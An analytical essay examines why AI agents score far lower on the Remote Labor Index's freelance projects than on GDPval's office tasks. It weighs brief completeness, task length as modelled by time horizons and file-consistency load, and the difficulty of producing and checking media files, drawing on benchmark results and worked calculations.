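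## How completely the work is specified

GPT-5 won or tied 39% of its comparisons on GDPval but passed only 1.7% of RLI's projects. A common explanation is that GDPval's tasks include everything the AI needs to know, whereas real clients are vague. Patwardhan and colleagues give this some support, describing their tasks as precisely specified and noting that in real life it often takes effort to find out what a task involves. If the explanation is right, agents would do far better at freelance work once clients wrote better briefs.

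A vague brief may leave out facts or files, such as the measurements of a room that an architect has to redraw. Skill can't replace these, so the worker has to ask or guess. The brief may also leave out the client's preferences, such as a dislike of green, in which case a worker can make a sensible choice and still disappoint the client. Clients also rarely write down professional standards, because a competent professional already knows, for example, that text shouldn't run off the page. *Specification completeness* is how much of what the worker needs to know is in the brief and input files, so it depends partly on who the worker is.

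### One dashboard, three briefs

In one of RLI's projects, a client wants an interactive web page where visitors can explore why some countries score higher than others in the World Happiness Report. The middle row of the table summarises the real brief, which Mazeika and colleagues published. The other two rows are made-up versions of the same job.

| Version | What the developer gets | What remains open |
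|---|---|---|
| Bare | A request for "a dashboard about happiness around the world" | The data, the year, what to compare, what kind of files to deliver |
| RLI's brief | A spreadsheet of scores; instructions for a shaded map, with names and values on hover or click, and a second chart linked to it; a request for a self-contained web package | Colours, the type of the second chart, what the client finds "intuitive, user-friendly" |
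| Detailed | All of the above, plus a colour scheme, fonts, a stacked bar chart and the order of its segments | Standards that the client didn't think of |

With the bare brief, even an excellent developer has to ask for the data or guess which data to use. With RLI's brief, the developer can finish the work, but the client may dislike the colours. The detailed brief removes that risk too.

None of the three mentions countries without a score. A carelessly written program may treat a missing score as zero and shade the country as the unhappiest in the world. An experienced developer would shade it grey without being told. The client could add this to the brief, but some other point would always be missing, and listing them all would take the kind of expertise the client is hiring a professional for.

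RLI's brief leaves a good deal to taste, but agents could still do this kind of work. Even in 2025, coding interactive data visualisations was one of the things they did well.

### GDPval with shorter requests

Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of specification directly by shortening GDPval's requests to an average of 42% of their original length. The shorter versions left out where to find particular data in the reference files, how to approach the problem, and details of how to format the result. GPT-5 then attempted the tasks, and human experts graded its work.

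GPT-5 did worse and struggled in particular to work out the missing context. Patwardhan and colleagues do not state the size of the drop in their text. They also used an earlier version of the task set, so this experiment's scores can't be compared with the published 39%.

A capable worker could have recovered most of what the shorter requests omitted, for example by searching a spreadsheet for the right column. The experiment therefore shows how well GPT-5 filled gaps, not how it performs when a fact is unavailable. It may also have been unfair to the model. If graders compared its work with the original human deliverables, the experts benefited even more than usual from having written the requests.

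The experts who graded GDPval's public tasks rated 89% of them as well specified, meaning that the instructions were about as clear and detailed as they would expect at work. They rated 8% as underspecified and fewer than 3% as overspecified. This suggests that GDPval's normal requests are not unrealistically complete. Perhaps they are realistic for the point at which GDPval starts, after someone has decided what to produce.

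### What RLI's briefs contain

Mazeika and colleagues also checked RLI's briefs for completeness and excluded work that depends on contact with the client. In some projects, the freelancer had delivered extra features that the brief did not mention. The researchers attached a note telling evaluators to ignore those extras, so that an AI would not be penalised for failing to guess them. Fewer than 20 projects have notes of any kind.

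Some of the published briefs are very precise. For the floor plan with the redesigned bathroom, the client explains the room numbers, says where the toilet goes, and asks for six furniture layouts with dimensions in feet and inches. Each bathroom option needs at least three pictures, each at least 1,200 pixels on the long edge. In July 2026 the Center for AI Safety reported that even Fable 5's version would not be acceptable as finished work. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of the bathroom made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was malformed. A vague brief is unlikely to explain either failure.

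Meanwhile, Manus succeeded in 2025 at making Halloween ads from a short brief, in which the client asked for "playful seasonal visuals" around their photos and text. Agents also did well at logos. Each requirement added to a brief leaves fewer acceptable answers, so agents may score lower on RLI projects with detailed briefs, the opposite of what the common explanation predicts. But this is an impression from a few examples, because Mazeika and colleagues don't report results by how detailed the brief was.

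The reasons evaluators gave for rejecting work support the same conclusion. In about 400 evaluations from 2025, 17.6% of AI deliverables had corrupted files, and 35.7% were incomplete, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. 14.8% were inconsistent, such as a house that changed appearance from one view to the next. Poor quality was the most common fault, at 45.6%. Some deliverables had more than one of these faults. Unstated requirements are most likely to matter in the poor-quality category, but it includes child-like drawings made of basic shapes, which a longer brief would not have fixed.

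Some RLI projects may be impossible to complete acceptably from the brief alone. The freelancer who did each job supplied the brief and files, and Mazeika and colleagues treat this as assurance that nothing is missing. But someone who has already dealt with the client may not notice what the written version lacks. For GDPval, another member of the occupation confirmed that the task was possible with the context provided. Mazeika and colleagues don't describe a similar check by an outside professional, and they did not give the briefs to new freelancers to see how often their work would pass.

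Later scores show that at least 51 of the briefs contained enough information for an AI to succeed. The percentages that Scale Labs listed in October 2026 correspond to 51 projects for Claude Opus 5.5, 50 for GPT-6 Astra and 43 for Fable 5.1. The best agent of 2025 had passed only six, and nobody had added detail to the briefs in the meantime.

### Standards that nobody writes down

The requirements that RLI's briefs leave unstated are mostly professional standards. In one project, a client wants a copy of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety found Fable 5's ring much better than those of earlier models but still unprofessional, because of its "low-effort rounded prong design". Prongs are the small metal claws that hold the stone. The published summary of the brief doesn't mention their shape,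 and few clients would think to specify it.

Mazeika and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried to grade projects with rubrics. A design could meet every listed requirement and still fall short of professional standards, so they switched to an overall judgement.

When OpenAI gave GPT-5 written professional standards on GDPval, the model still broke them in most of its slide decks. The standards made up most of an improved prompt that helped raise GPT-5's score by about five points. They included making charts large enough to read, avoiding characters that display badly, and inspecting every page for cut-off or overlapping text. The share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell only from 86% to 64%, so the lack of written instructions was the smaller part of the problem.

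Agents may also know standards that they fail to apply. In the July 2026 tests on RLI, the Center for AI Safety had a second agent review each deliverable as a demanding client would and send it back for revision, which improved the results. Any standards the reviewer applied beyond the brief must have come from the model's own knowledge, unless the Center added them to the reviewer's instructions.

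Models miss unwritten requirements even when the work involves no drawing or 3D software. In *Implicit Intelligence*, Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026) tested whether models meet expectations that users would find too obvious to mention. For instance, someone who asks an assistant to delete old documents to free up space does not want to lose active projects or files that have no backup. The best of 16 models, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3% of 205 simulated scenarios. The researchers kept only scenarios that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed, so the figure doesn't show how often models miss such requirements in ordinary use. The requirements also depend on common sense rather than professional knowledge.

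GDPval also has unwritten standards, as GPT-5's losses over formatting showed, so these standards can't by themselves explain why the two tests disagree. But a language model can probably meet the standards for a written report more easily than it can judge the geometry of a ring.

### When facts really are missing

Two benchmarks from 2026 show how much missing information can hurt AI performance. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took programming and database tasks that leading models could usually solve and removed, blurred or contradicted three to five pieces of information in each. One task asks for a count of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick".

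The agent can ask questions of a simulated colleague, played by another language model. The colleague reveals a missing fact only if the agent asks about it, and otherwise replies that the question is irrelevant. The researchers kept a task only if models almost never solved it without asking and at least one model usually solved it with full information. The table shows the share of tasks that each model solved in at least one of three attempts.

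| Model | Database tasks, full information | Database tasks, has to ask | Programming tasks, full information | Programming tasks, has to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 67.3% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |

The models could do the work and had a way to get the facts, but they asked too few questions or the wrong ones. The GPT models rarely noticed that anything was missing. Claude often recognised in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted its work anyway.

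A model can't do well simply by asking about everything, because Trinh and colleagues also score the questions themselves. If *P* is the share of questions that concern a real gap and *R* is the share of gaps that the agent asks about, the score is

2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

An agent that finds four of five gaps but asks 50 questions has *R* = 80% and *P* = 8%, and scores only 14.5%. When the researchers rewarded a smaller open model for useful questions during training, it asked better questions and succeeded more often. Training on database tasks also improved its results on programming tasks, and vice versa.

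Newer models are much better at this. On Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard in early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 scored 79.7%, Claude Fable 5.2 77.3% and GPT-6 Astra 65.3%, against 9.7% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.3%, well above the average of about 24% in the original paper, so the test procedure may have changed. But even within the leaderboard, the best Claude score is about twice that of Opus 4.6.

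HiL-Bench shows that missing information alone can produce a difference in results as large as the one between GDPval and RLI. But its designers withheld several details that an AI could not guess from every task, whereas RLI's reviewers tried to fill in such details.

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) made less drastic changes, deleting one or two pieces of information from requests. On a set of tasks that require software tools, Claude Opus 4.5 solved all the original versions and 47% of the incomplete ones. The latter figure rose to 78% when it could ask a simulated user questions. Half of these incomplete requests were ones that agents had consistently failed in a trial, so ordinary carelessness by a client would probably reduce success less.

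Opus 4.5 solved between 37% and 42% of the tasks when they lacked part of the goal, the constraints or the inputs, but 92% when they lacked background, such as which team should receive a report. The 92% figure seems to come from only about a dozen cases. Vague wording could do more harm than leaving a detail out, because an agent that read "the file" often picked one with confidence, but was more likely to notice a complete omission and ask about it.

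### Asking about preferences

RLI's agents were told not to ask questions, so they could not learn a client's tastes. Letting them ask might not have helped much in 2025, because models tend not to ask about taste. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tested models by having them interview a client to discover unstated requirements. The models uncovered a fair share of the requirements about content and interaction, but nearly all of them uncovered less than 1% of those about style, such as how a product should look. This is easy to improve. In *From Chat to Interview* (2026), an agent with structured guidance on what to ask uncovered 55% of the style requirements.

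Preferences should matter less on RLI than in a real commission, because Mazeika and colleagues told evaluators to judge as a reasonable client would, not by their own taste. A design in an unexpected colour can therefore pass. But evaluators see it beside the human's version, which reflects what the real client wanted and may influence them.

Toloka's *Tendem* (2025) comes closest to testing clarification on freelance work, although Toloka makes the system it evaluates. Tendem's AI reads the files, asks the client questions and drafts a plan, and human experts then supervise and correct its work. On 94 tasks modelled on freelance marketplace jobs, raters judged 74.5% of Tendem's results good enough to hand to a client, compared with 53.2% for freelancers hired on Upwork and 40.4% for ChatGPT agent.

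Tendem's lead doesn't show how much the questions helped, because the system also had human experts and several rounds of checking. Toloka credits the whole system rather than any one part. The tasks also came with clear acceptance criteria, which left less to clarify. Only one rater judged each result.

The other two results are more informative about specification. The freelancers, whom Toloka had chosen largely for their low price, fell short on nearly half the tasks despite the clear criteria. A complete brief doesn't guarantee good work from people either, so a newly hired freelancer might fail many of RLI's projects even if the briefs are entirely adequate.

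ChatGPT agent is the more striking case, because its automation rate on RLI was only 1.3%. Both sets of tasks imitate or come from freelance marketplaces, and both had carefully written requirements. But Toloka's tasks are largely collecting contact details, organising data and writing market research, and its raters did not require the AI to match a professional's version. These differences seem more likely to explain the contrast than the completeness of the briefs.

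### How much of the gap specification explains

A rough calculation gives a sense of the possible size. Suppose that RLI's briefs were as incomplete as the requests in Pu and colleagues' test, and that GPT-5 would lose the same proportion of its GDPval score as Claude Opus 4.5 lost there. Its score would be

0.47 × 39% ≈ 18%.

GPT-5 actually passed 1.7% of RLI's projects, so an elevenfold difference would remain. This is only an illustration, because the tests measure success differently. Still, the assumption probably favors the common explanation, since RLI's reviewers had tried to remove this kind of defect.

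Missing facts and files therefore probably explain little of the gap, and preferences perhaps explain some of the failures in design work. Unwritten professional standards matter more, but a longer brief would help only where the agent can meet a standard once it knows it. Running the same agents again with the relevant standards spelled out in RLI's briefs would be a good way to find out how often they can.

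## How long the work takes and how large it is

RLI's projects took people much longer than GDPval's tasks, so the two tests may measure the same ability on jobs of different lengths. An agent that can write a memo that would take a person two hours may still make a mistake somewhere in a week-long job. If that explains the gap between the two tests' results, making agents reliable over longer jobs should be enough to close it.

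GDPval's tasks take an expert 7 hours on average, and RLI's projects took freelancers an average of 28.9 hours, about four times as long. A few long projects, of up to 450 hours, raise RLI's average. The median is 11.5 hours for RLI and 5 hours for GDPval's public tasks, so the typical RLI project is only a little more than twice as long.

All of these figures come from workers' own reports rather than timed measurements. GDPval's experts reported how long their own tasks take, and other people in the same occupation checked their answers. Patwardhan and colleagues also give two averages for the public tasks, 6.7 hours in their cost analysis and 9.5 hours in a summary table. The freelancers behind RLI often rounded their hours, and Mazeika and colleagues have no times for 16% of the projects. The RLI average still looks realistic for freelance work, because it matches the average for 275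 completed Upwork jobs that the researchers sampled as a check.

### Why longer work should be harder

Suppose that a job has *n* steps, that an agent gets each step wrong with probability *ε*, and that a single mistake ruins the result. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) describes this simple model, in which the chance of success is

(1 − *ε*)^*n*.

An agent with a 1% error rate per step completes a 10-step job 90% of the time, a 69-step job half the time and a 300-step job 5% of the time. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length of the job it can finish half the time.

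Real work is more forgiving because an agent can notice a mistake and fix it. But longer jobs tend to produce more files that must agree with one another. Three files make three pairs to check, and twelve make 66. In RLI's floor-plan project, the client wants separate lighting, plumbing, electrical and flooring plans for the chosen furniture layout, so moving one wall may mean changing every drawing. A longer list of deliverables also gives the agent more chances to leave something out.

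In GDPval, Patwardhan and colleagues found that models' win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and declined steadily as tasks got longer.

### The time-horizon model

The best-known measure of the effect of task length comes from METR, a research organisation that tests what AI agents can do on their own. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI agents attempt the same tasks. It used each agent's successes and failures to fit a curve relating its chance of success to task length. A model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which that chance is 50%. The agent usually works several times faster than a person.

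The curve is easiest to read in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If *p* is the chance of success, *h* the time horizon and *t* the length of the task, then

*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h*/*t*)^*b*.

The exponent *b* is the slope, which sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. With a slope of 1, doubling the length halves the odds, and with a slope of 2, it quarters them.

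This gives a way to test whether length could produce the gap between 47.6% and 2.5%. At 7 hours, a success rate of 47.6% means odds of about 0.91. With a slope of 1, the odds at 28.9 hours would be

0.91 × 7/28.9 ≈ 0.22,

which is a success rate of 18%. To get down to 2.5%, the slope would have to be about 2.5.

METR's results imply much smaller slopes. At a success rate of 80%, the odds are 4, so the slope follows from the lengths at which a model succeeds 50% and 80% of the time:

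*b* = ln 4 / ln(*h*₅₀/*h*₈₀).

In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) put Claude Opus 4.6's 50% length at about 12 hours and its 80% length at about 70 minutes, which gives a slope of about 0.6. METR also tried a single slope for all models, and this predicted results on unseen tasks better than separate slopes did. METR's figures imply that the shared slope is about 0.84. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) suggests, from METR's earlier data, that the 80% length is about a quarter of the 50% length, which would make the slope 1.

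| Slope | Where it comes from | Predicted success at 11.5 hours | Predicted success at 28.9 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | METR's curve for Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 28% |
| 0.84 | METR's common slope for all models | 37% | 22% |
| 1 | METR's earlier data | 36% | 18% |
| 2.5 | Value needed to reach RLI's 2.5% | 21% | 2.6% |

The two scores in this calculation come from different agents, Claude Opus 4.1 on GDPval and Manus on RLI. Using GPT-5's scores on both tests instead makes almost no difference. Its drop from 39% on GDPval to 1.7% on RLI would require a slope of about 2.6.

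### Could the true slope be steeper?

METR's slopes may be too shallow. Models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens the whole curve. When METR replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, the 50% length fell to 9 hours and the 80% length rose to just over 2 hours, which implies a slope of roughly 1. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that one person's time is usually within a factor of three of a task's true length. A rough correction for these errors raised the implied slope for Opus 4.6 only from 0.6 to about 0.8.

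A more serious problem is that task length may not affect difficulty equally across the whole range. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming a constant slope. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increases between 2 and 30 minutes, but rises steadily with the logarithm of human time elsewhere. A single slope fitted to the whole range would therefore understate the effect of length on jobs of several hours.

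There is also little data on such jobs. When METR (2026) announced a larger set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. None of the tasks was longer than 30 hours. A slope of 2.5 for long projects is therefore hard to rule out with METR's data alone.

The spread of lengths within RLI provides a better test, because it does not depend on the slope at all. According to Mazeika and colleagues, the completion times roughly follow a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The standard deviation of the logarithms follows from the mean and the median:

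√(2 ln(28.9/11.5)) ≈ 1.36.

On such a curve, about 36% of projects take less than 7 hours. That is about 86 of the 240, if the projects with no recorded time are similar to the rest. GPT-5 passed only four projects. Even if all four were short, its pass rate on the short projects would be about 5%, compared with 39% on GDPval. Most of the gap therefore remains when the work is no longer than GDPval's average.

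Models have since improved rapidly, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. But Claude Opus 4.6 attempted both METR's tasks and RLI, so its results on the two can be compared directly. Its horizon of about 12 hours is slightly longer than the median RLI project. If the same horizon applied to freelance work, it would have passed about half of the projects, but it passed ten (4.17%).

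### Success and length within RLI

The low scores of 2025 showed almost nothing about which projects agents could do, because six passes are too few to reveal a pattern. By July 2026, agents had passed enough projects for the Center for AI Safety to group the projects by how long they had taken a person. The success rates of the models it examined stayed flat or rose slightly as projects got longer. The Center concluded that the time-horizon model fits RLI poorly, although it works in narrower fields such as coding.

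Models fail at some work that a skilled person does quickly, such as transcribing a piece of music or playtesting a real-time game. Digital art and programming can take a person hours, but a model may finish in minutes. The time a person needs depends partly on how fast people can draw or type, which doesn't indicate how hard the work is for a model.

Manus's scores were too low for an effect of length to show. Low scores are a less convincing explanation for the lack of a visible effect in Fable 5's results, since it passed 38 projects. With a slope of 1 and the spread of lengths described above, about five in six of those passes would have come from the shorter half of the projects. Chance could weaken that pattern, but it is unlikely to remove it.

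RLI mixes many fields, and its longer projects may be concentrated in fields where AI does well. If so, greater length could make work harder in every field without visibly affecting the combined results.

| | Short projects passed | Long projects passed |
|---|---|---|
| Interactive web pages | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Music transcription | 3 of 60 (5%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |
| Both fields together | 13 of 80 (16%) | 15 of 80 (19%) |

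The Center has not published a breakdown by length within each field, so this may well be happening in RLI. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* supports the idea somewhat, because METR expects time horizons to differ between kinds of work by several orders of magnitude. Even among METR's tasks, which are mostly software, length leaves much of the variation in success unexplained. GPT-5, whose time horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

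*InteractiveWorld* (2026), a benchmark for AI assistants that act in an interactive environment, measured task length by the number of actions in a reference solution. It compared each of its 120 tasks only with others of the same family. Across eight models, success fell by 43 percentage points from the shortest tasks to the longest. The researchers warn that length may not be the cause, because longer tasks may also require more searching or have stricter safety rules.

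Length probably makes work harder within a field. But a mix of fields could hide this effect in RLI only if the differences between fields were at least as large as the effect. Even if the effect is hidden, length can't be the main explanation of the gap, because GPT-5 failed nearly all of the short projects too.

### Large workspaces

A job can take a long time without being complicated. METR points out that solving a thousand one-hour maths problems isn't a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one problem each. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where fixing one problem reveals another that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. The number of files and stages, and how much they depend on one another, may therefore matter more than the number of hours.

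*DAYJOB* (Finley, Panavas and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office work with many more files than GDPval has. Professionals in health care and finance wrote 130 tasks for the data company Surge AI. Each task consists of a short request, like one a colleague might send, and a folder that mixes relevant and irrelevant documents.

| Average per task | GDPval, public tasks | DAYJOB, health care | DAYJOB, finance |
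|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated human time | 6.7 hours | 13.6 hours | 16.6 hours |
| Input files | 1.2 | 19.8 | 25.7 |
| Length of request | 337 words | 49 words | 81 words |

In one task, a fund administrator provides a folder of 13 files and asks whether anything should stop a new client's first reports from going out that day. A screenshot shows one share price in South African cents, but somebody has entered it as rand, so a holding worth about $260,000 appears to be worth $26 million. GPT-5.6 Sol found two smaller pricing errors with a net effect of $132,000 and recommended holding the reports, but it missed the rand error. The task is difficult because someone has to notice that two of the files don't match, even though correcting the price would take a person very little time.

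On DAYJOB, the best model in September 2026, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 24.7% of its attempts in health care and 23.9% in finance. These rates are close to its 21.25% on RLI, although DAYJOB requires no animation or 3D modelling. Office work can therefore produce scores about as low as RLI's, at least under a pass rule as strict as DAYJOB's, which requires an attempt to meet every item on a rubric that typically has about 50.

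Under such a rule, small errors can add up to a low score. If an agent met each of 47 requirements 97% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would meet all of them in only

0.97^47 ≈ 24%

of attempts. But the same assumptions predict that about 98% of attempts would meet at least nine tenths of the requirements. In health care, Claude Opus 5.5 managed this in only 62.4% of attempts. Its errors must therefore bunch together, either because some tasks are much harder than others or because one wrong figure or assumption spoils many parts of the work. Finley and colleagues found examples of the latter, including a store-expansion plan whose forecasts added customers' returns to sales instead of subtracting them.

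DAYJOB can't show how much of the difficulty comes from the number of files, because its requests are also much shorter than GDPval's and its pass rule is different. Running the same tasks with only the relevant files in the folder would isolate the effect of the extra files. Finley and colleagues give no pass rate for human professionals, who might well miss an item or two out of 50.

### Projects with many stages

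In *DeliverBench* (November 2026), Liu, Chen and colleagues tested whether agents could keep a whole project in order as it changed. They worked with 13 experts to reconstruct 11 real projects that originally took weeks or months, including a company refinancing, an audit and an interior design job. Together, the projects have 150 linked subtasks and 661 input files, and nearly two thirds of the files arrive after the work has started. The agent builds on its own earlier files, so a mistake it doesn't correct stays in the project.

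An AI judge scored each subtask out of 100 when the agent submitted it, then scored the final package. Claude Opus 5 did best, averaging 79.8 on the subtasks and 65.0 on the final packages. All seven systems scored lower on the final packages, by 11.3 to 18.5 points. Claude scored at least 90 on half of its subtasks, but no system reached 90 on the final package for any project.

Agents often recorded a correction without applying it to the rest of the work. In a review of a manufacturer's finances, a client corrected a planned payment from 48.4 million yuan to 42.5 million. The agent wrote the new amount in its change notes but left the old one in the schedule that fed its calculations. In the audit, all seven systems responded to the reviewers' comments, but only four passed a check that they had carried the changes into other files, and only one passed a check that a reader could trace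 the changes from file to file.

Despite these examples, the scores don't support attributing the whole drop to poor coordination. The final packages scored higher on consistency between files (system averages of 50.9 to 73.0) than on the quality of the individual files (38.1 to 65.7). Part of the drop may also come from a change in what is scored, since the final score covers only some of the subtask requirements and adds new ones.

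Claude's scores also don't simply fall as the number of subtasks rises. It scored 78 on a financial research project with six subtasks, 84 on a fraud investigation with 14, and 41 on the refinancing with 13. In the fraud investigation, it failed to submit a required workbook and scored zero on that subtask. During the next subtask, it noticed the file was missing and rebuilt it, with 3,327 rows of transactions. The simple model of accumulating errors doesn't account for this ability to repair earlier work.

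RLI's instructions don't change during a project, but agents have to keep their files consistent. Inconsistencies were too rare to explain most of the failures in 2025. Mazeika and colleagues found them in only 14.8% of deliverables, so fixing all of them would have raised the success rate by at most about 15 percentage points. Incomplete work was more common, but even a project with only one file to deliver can end up incomplete.

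## Kinds of work, file formats and media

In February 2026, Brand and Burnham gave two reasons why models did so much worse on RLI than on GDPval: RLI's projects take longer, and AI is generally weaker with images, sound and video than with text. Length explains little, since GPT-5 also failed nearly all the short projects. The difference in media may explain more, because GDPval's tasks usually end in a document, a spreadsheet or slides, whereas many RLI projects end in a video, a 3D model or a piece of music. If agents can handle office files but not media, both headline figures from 2025 could be accurate for the work they cover, and most of the gap would disappear in a comparison of similar jobs.

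### What each test contains

Seven categories account for about 69% of RLI, according to Neurohive's article on the benchmark, *Remote Labor Index: Top AI Agents Successfully Complete 2.5% of Freelance Projects*. The project counts below are calculated from the article's percentages.

| Category | Share of RLI | Projects, approximately |
|---|---|---|
| Video and animation | 13% | 31 |
| 3D modelling and computer-aided design (CAD) | 12% | 29 |
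| Graphic design | 11% | 26 |
| Game development | 10% | 24 |
| Audio production | 10% | 24 |
| Architecture | 7% | 17 |
| Product design | 6% | 14 |

Music composition, which Mazeika and colleagues count separately from other audio work, makes up roughly another 6%. That leaves about a quarter of the benchmark, or 60 projects, and much of that is also visual work, such as illustration, logos and interior design. Only nine of RLI's 23 categories resemble office work: management consulting, market research, contract law, translation, language tutoring and interpretation, data entry, data analysis, data extraction, and presentation design.

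GDPval is nearly the opposite. The tasks Brand and Burnham summarise include a price quote for medical equipment in Excel, a PDF report on an insurance claim, and an email answering a question about a retirement savings plan. They found that over half of the tasks depend on research. GDPval includes some media work, and Patwardhan and colleagues mention CAD files, photographs, audio and video. But according to Neurohive, its files come in 24 types, compared with 72 in RLI. At least three quarters of its public tasks require at most one finished file.

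Mazeika and colleagues argue that RLI's mix of projects is much closer to real freelance work than that of earlier benchmarks. They had a language model sort each benchmark's projects into software, research and writing, or anything else. For the freelance market, they sorted the names of Upwork's categories instead of individual jobs, so a category with a few jobs counted as much as one with thousands. They acknowledge that actual jobs lean more towards software. Their comparison shows that RLI covers more kinds of work than earlier benchmarks, but not that its projects are typical of freelance jobs.

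### Why media files are hard for an agent

A language model can check a report it has written by reading it. Checking most other kinds of files takes extra steps, and the model can fail at each of them.

The agent first has to turn text into a file. It can write code that builds the file, call a separate generator for images, speech or video, or operate desktop software with simulated mouse clicks. Code works well for simple office files. On GDPval, OpenAI's models had program libraries for Word, Excel and PowerPoint that can add a heading or fill in a cell with one line of code. Slides are harder because the code has to give every text box a position and a size, and a sentence that is slightly too long runs into the next box. A 3D model of a ring consists almost entirely of positions and sizes, including the curve of the band and the exact points where the metal touches the stone.

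A generator avoids all this, but it returns only a picture or a film, so a client who gets a picture of a house can't move a wall in it. Mazeika and colleagues, in their training for evaluators, warned of agents that used an image generator although the client had explicitly asked for vector graphics, which store shapes instead of dots and so stay sharp at any size. The agent's work also has the generator's weaknesses. Brand and Burnham point out that the video generator in RLI's first round was bad at showing text, a handicap in an advertisement.

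Once the file exists, the agent has to inspect it. It needs to view a 3D model from several angles, because a gap between a stone and its setting may be invisible from the front. A one-minute video at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames, so an agent that looks at one frame per second sees about 4% of them and can easily miss a flicker or a badly timed cut. Sound is often harder to check, because many models accept images but not audio and have to rely on transcripts or graphs of the sound. Patwardhan and colleagues' automated grader, which was based on GPT-5, struggled with any sound other than speech.

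Interactive work is harder still to inspect. In one RLI project, a client wants a browser game called "Mega Merge", in which objects fall into a box and matching ones merge into something bigger. The objects should bounce slightly, a marker should show where the next one will land, and dropping and merging should each make a satisfying sound. The game must also work on phones and stay under 5 MB. An agent can write code that runs without an error but produces an unplayable game, for example because the objects jam near the top. To catch such problems, the agent has to play the game, reacting in real time and listening to the sounds. Mazeika and colleagues attribute many of the failures in 2025 to agents that could not check and correct their own work, especially in architecture, game development and web development.

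The files also have to match one another. An architect's pictures of a house mostly match because they all come from the same 3D model. An agent can easily make a single picture with an image generator, but if it requests each view separately, it may get a slightly different house each time. Mazeika and colleagues noticed inconsistencies especially in work made with image generators.

### Formatting errors in GDPval

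Office files cause similar but milder problems. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 made for GDPval contained stray black squares. These were probably characters that the font could not display, since the prompt that eliminated them banned an unusual kind of hyphen and recommended widely available fonts. GPT-5 had checked its finished work as images in only 15% of cases, so it usually could not have noticed the squares. The new prompt raised that share to 97%, but most of its slide decks still had egregious errors.

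The ability to make files also affected which model came first. Patwardhan and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every type of deliverable except plain text, where GPT-5 led. Claude's overall lead on GDPval therefore came entirely from tasks that required other formats, such as PDFs, spreadsheets and slides. This comparison doesn't show how much harder it is to produce a formatted file than plain text, because the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations than the others.

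Both tests penalise agents for files that look bad. An ugly slide may still contain a sound analysis, but an animation or a ring design that looks wrong is of little use to a client.

### How agents failed and succeeded on RLI in 2025

Mazeika and colleagues grouped the faults that evaluators had found in about 400 evaluations.

| Fault | Share of AI deliverables | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% | Robotic voice-overs; web games that work but have amateurish graphics |
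| Incomplete work | 35.7% | Missing parts or source files; videos cut short |
| Technical or file problems | 17.6% | Empty or corrupted files; unusable formats |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A building that looks different in each picture |

These shares add up to 113.7% because a deliverable could have more than one fault. If every deliverable had at least one of the four faults, as Mazeika and colleagues' description implies, at most 13.7% had more than one. Scale AI, however, wrote that failed projects often had several.

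At most 53.3% of the failed deliverables were incomplete or had technical problems (35.7% plus 17.6%). The other 46.7% or more were complete and usable but of poor quality or inconsistent, so nearly half of the failures would have remained even if agents had delivered complete, working files. The true share is probably higher, because evaluators could stop as soon as they found a fatal flaw. If a video would not open, for example, they could not judge its animation.

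The six agents in the first round passed 25 projects in total, counting a project once for each agent that passed it. Most were creative jobs, especially with audio and images. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, and joined voice-overs to opening and closing music. They also made advertisements and logos. The other successes included written reports, data retrieval and interactive charts.

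Many of the successes were audio and image files, so media formats can't be the obstacle in themselves. The successful jobs seem to require mainly one operation. Software that separates voices from music already exists, so the agent only has to run it, and an image generator can produce a logo in one step. By contrast, one of the public RLI projects is an arrangement of "Singing in the Rain" for a specified list of instruments, which took the freelancer 30 hours. The arranger has to write a separate part for each instrument and make all the parts sound good together.

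### Three projects from 2026

By July 2026, agents were failing in less basic ways, as three projects published by the Center for AI Safety show.

One job is to copy an engagement ring but with a differently cut stone. The client supplies a photograph and a table of specifications. The new stone is marquise-cut (narrow and pointed at both ends), so it needs a new setting. Scale AI described an agent's 2025 attempt at what seems to be the same job. The agent ignored the client's file and submitted two new AI-generated pictures of rings that did not match each other. In 2026 Fable 5 did model the ring, though with crude prongs.

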